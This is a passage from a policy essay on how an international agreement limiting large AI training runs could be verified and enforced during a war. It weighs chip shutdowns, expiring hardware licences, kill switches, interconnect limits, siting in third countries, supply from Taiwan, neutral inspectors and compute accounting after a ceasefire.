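Together, these methods would have a fair chance of revealing a large new data centre while it was under construction. They would be much less likely to show, within 12 days, that a known data centre had switched from military work to a forbidden training run.

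### Switching the chips off

Article VII of the MIRI draft would require a site's owner to turn off the AI chips there if the technical body could no longer tell whether the site was complying.

A government at war is unlikely to turn off computers that its forces are using just because an enemy cannot see what they are running. The United States or China could also veto an order to shut them down. Even if the host country obeyed, inspectors or some other approved method would have to keep confirming that the chips were off, which would raise the same problem of access.

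Supporters could reply that idle chips are easier to check from a distance than busy ones. A data centre that is shut down gives off little heat, so satellites could do much of the checking. The rule might work for civilian sites that the armed forces did not need, especially if the host was fighting a country outside the agreement and still wanted good relations with the other members. Satellites would have to check often, because the owner could restart the chips quickly. With one pass a day, 100,000 H100s could exceed the draft's limit between passes.

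Expiring licences could work even if the host country refused to cooperate. Scher and colleagues mention this option but leave it out of their draft. Hardware locks would stop new AI chips from working unless several countries regularly renewed their licences. If a country withdrew or expelled inspectors, the others could stop renewing its licences. The length of a licence would then limit how long a forbidden run could last. A 30-day licence would allow 100,000 H100s to perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP after the last renewal. Licences would have to last less than 12 days to keep the total below 10²⁶ FLOP, and less than three hours to keep it below 10²⁴.

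With licences that short, a country's hospitals and banks could lose their AI systems whenever foreign officials failed to send a renewal or a damaged cable kept it from arriving. A government would also expect an enemy to refuse renewal on the first day of a war, so it might hoard older chips without locks. Requiring several parties to agree before anyone could refuse a renewal would reduce the danger, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends that kind of safeguard for monitoring tools that can also enforce rules. But a country at war would still have to trust those parties, and its engineers would have physical access to the chips and plenty of time to attack the locks.

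Mutual kill switches would go further by letting American and Chinese officials permanently shut off each other's large clusters. They would favour whoever acted first, although supporters could argue that having so much to lose would deter both countries from breaking the agreement. A country planning to use its switch could disconnect its own data centres beforehand, leaving the other unable to shut them off. Fear of this could make a crisis more dangerous. Finke hopes governments will build infrastructure for enforcing an agreement, but he designs his proposal on the assumption that no member can halt another's AI development alone.

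### A limit that leaves the chips running

A government at war might more readily accept a limit on how its chips are connected. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group but links between groups too slow for efficient training. The chips could still run existing models that answer in text, and foreign officials could not interrupt that work.

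At the efficiency assumed above, one group of 128 H100s would need about three months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and 25 years to reach 10²⁶. According to the paper, existing technology would need only minor changes.

Technicians could still rewire the site after the inspectors left. If the rewiring took a month, breakout to 10²⁶ FLOP on 100,000 H100s would take about six weeks instead of 12 days. That delay would be useful, but a seal would reveal the rewiring only if it could send an alarm or somebody returned to check it. Training methods that need less communication between chips would also weaken the limit, and the limit would do nothing to prevent dangerous uses of existing models.

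### Data centres in third countries

Scher and colleagues also mention putting important AI data centres in third countries, where someone could seize or destroy the equipment if its owner left the agreement. During a war, the host country could still admit inspectors.

A great power would be reluctant to depend on a foreign government for computing in wartime. The host might side with the enemy, give in to threats or cut the connection. Supporters of moving clusters abroad could answer that only those capable of the largest training runs would have to move, and that the armed forces could keep smaller ones at home. This answer is less convincing because large clusters also run the models that armed forces use.

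The fighting in the Gulf in 2026 showed that a site in a third country may also be attacked. The Amazon data centres that Iranian drones damaged in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March were still offline in September, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that Amazon had given no timetable for recovery. In July Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have hit Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, and Iranian media said the hub had been destroyed, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). The evidence for this claim is much weaker than for the March attacks. Both countries have close military ties with the United States, so a host without such ties might be safer.

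*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some Amazon customers lost data permanently. An inspectorate that stored its monitoring records only at the inspected site could lose them in the same way, so it would need copies in another country. The host might object to sending a detailed record of its computing abroad. Encryption could help if the inspectorate and the host each held part of the key.

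Attacks could also make data centres harder to monitor. The UAE has considered putting them underground, according to Tom's Hardware. Wasil and colleagues list underground construction among the ways to hide a data centre from satellites. A foreign analyst who saw a country digging might not know whether it was protecting its computers from drones or hiding them from treaty partners.

### Chip supply in a war over Taiwan

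The Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for making the advanced processors in AI chips, according to Scher and colleagues. Probably only two or three factories can run the process that produces most of these processors, so a blockade or bombing could cut off much of the world's supply.

Losing Taiwan's factories would not make an immediate breakout much slower, because chips already in data centres would keep working. The effect would grow over the following years, mostly by stopping breakout from getting faster rather than by slowing it down. Suppose a country starts with 100,000 H100s, gets no replacements and loses a fifth of its remaining chips each year. After three years it would have about 51,000, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take 23 days instead of 12. If its stock had doubled every six months, as in Gan's model, the run would take less than four and a half hours.

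The loss might also affect the two powers unequally. China has an emerging domestic supply chain for AI chips, so it might recover sooner than the United States, although TSMC also makes advanced chips in Arizona. A government that expected bombs or breakdowns to shrink its stock of chips further would have a reason to start a large training run early. Irreplaceable chips would also be more tempting targets.

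### Neutral inspectors and a wartime clause

Inspectors from countries outside the war could continue some visits, as IAEA staff have in Ukraine. A resident team already at a data centre when the war began might not have to cross a front line until its next rotation. The team could also limit its reports to whether the site was complying.

Even so brief a report could help an enemy. If the team at a bombed data centre reported the next day that the site was complying, the attacker could infer that it was still working. The inspectorate could avoid this by reporting weekly on the whole country instead of daily on each site. A week is still shorter than a 12-day breakout, but weekly reports would leave other governments only a few days to respond. The MIRI draft would have to change first, because it requires the technical body to give the United States and China everything it learns. The inspectorate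 would also need enough experts from countries that neither power regarded as allied with the other, and there may not be many such experts.

A wartime clause could decide in advance which obligations a member may suspend. The naval treaties let a member at war judge this for itself, and in 1939 Britain suspended all its obligations. A stricter AI agreement could let a member suspend visits only at sites that were close to fighting or doing military work, while the training limit, the sealed sensors and the slow connections between groups of chips remained in place. It could also allow suspension only for wars on the member's own territory.

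The main argument against a clause allowing suspension during armed conflict is that a government could use it as an excuse to escape inspections, perhaps by exaggerating a border clash or classifying all its data centres as military. But a country at war would probably close its sites to inspectors even without the clause, and the clause would at least require it to state which rules it was still following. Other members could then treat a breach of those rules as a clear warning.

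### A protocol for resuming inspections

Governments could also agree before any war on how inspectors would return. The protocol could set a deadline after a ceasefire for the host to declare its surviving chips. It could also set the order in which inspectors would then read the sealed sensors, count the chips and make up missed visits. The parties to the Florence Agreement rescheduled inspections in Yugoslavia in 1999 without such a plan, but they had only seven postponed visits to arrange.

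Inspectors would then have to work out what the chips had done during the gap. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre uses a checked record of its work to show that it had too little chip time left over for a violation.

Suppose a site with 10,000 H100s had been closed to inspectors for 100 days, which is a million chip-days. If inspectors could account for 80% of those chip-days, the other 200,000 would be enough for about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. They could rule out a run of 10²⁶ FLOP at that site but not one of 10²⁴, which needs only about 11,700 chip-days. To rule out the smaller run, they would have to account for almost 99% of the chip-days. Few military users would explain that much of their wartime computing to foreign inspectors, even after a ceasefire.

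The accounting would also come too late to undo a violation, since no inspector could prove that the host had deleted every copy of a forbidden model. Supporters could reply that the prospect of discovery would deter a government that needed trade or loans after the war. If a violation were discovered, other members would also know what they were facing. But a host that had trained a forbidden model would fear the accounting more than the visits themselves, and might keep inspectors out long after the fighting ended.
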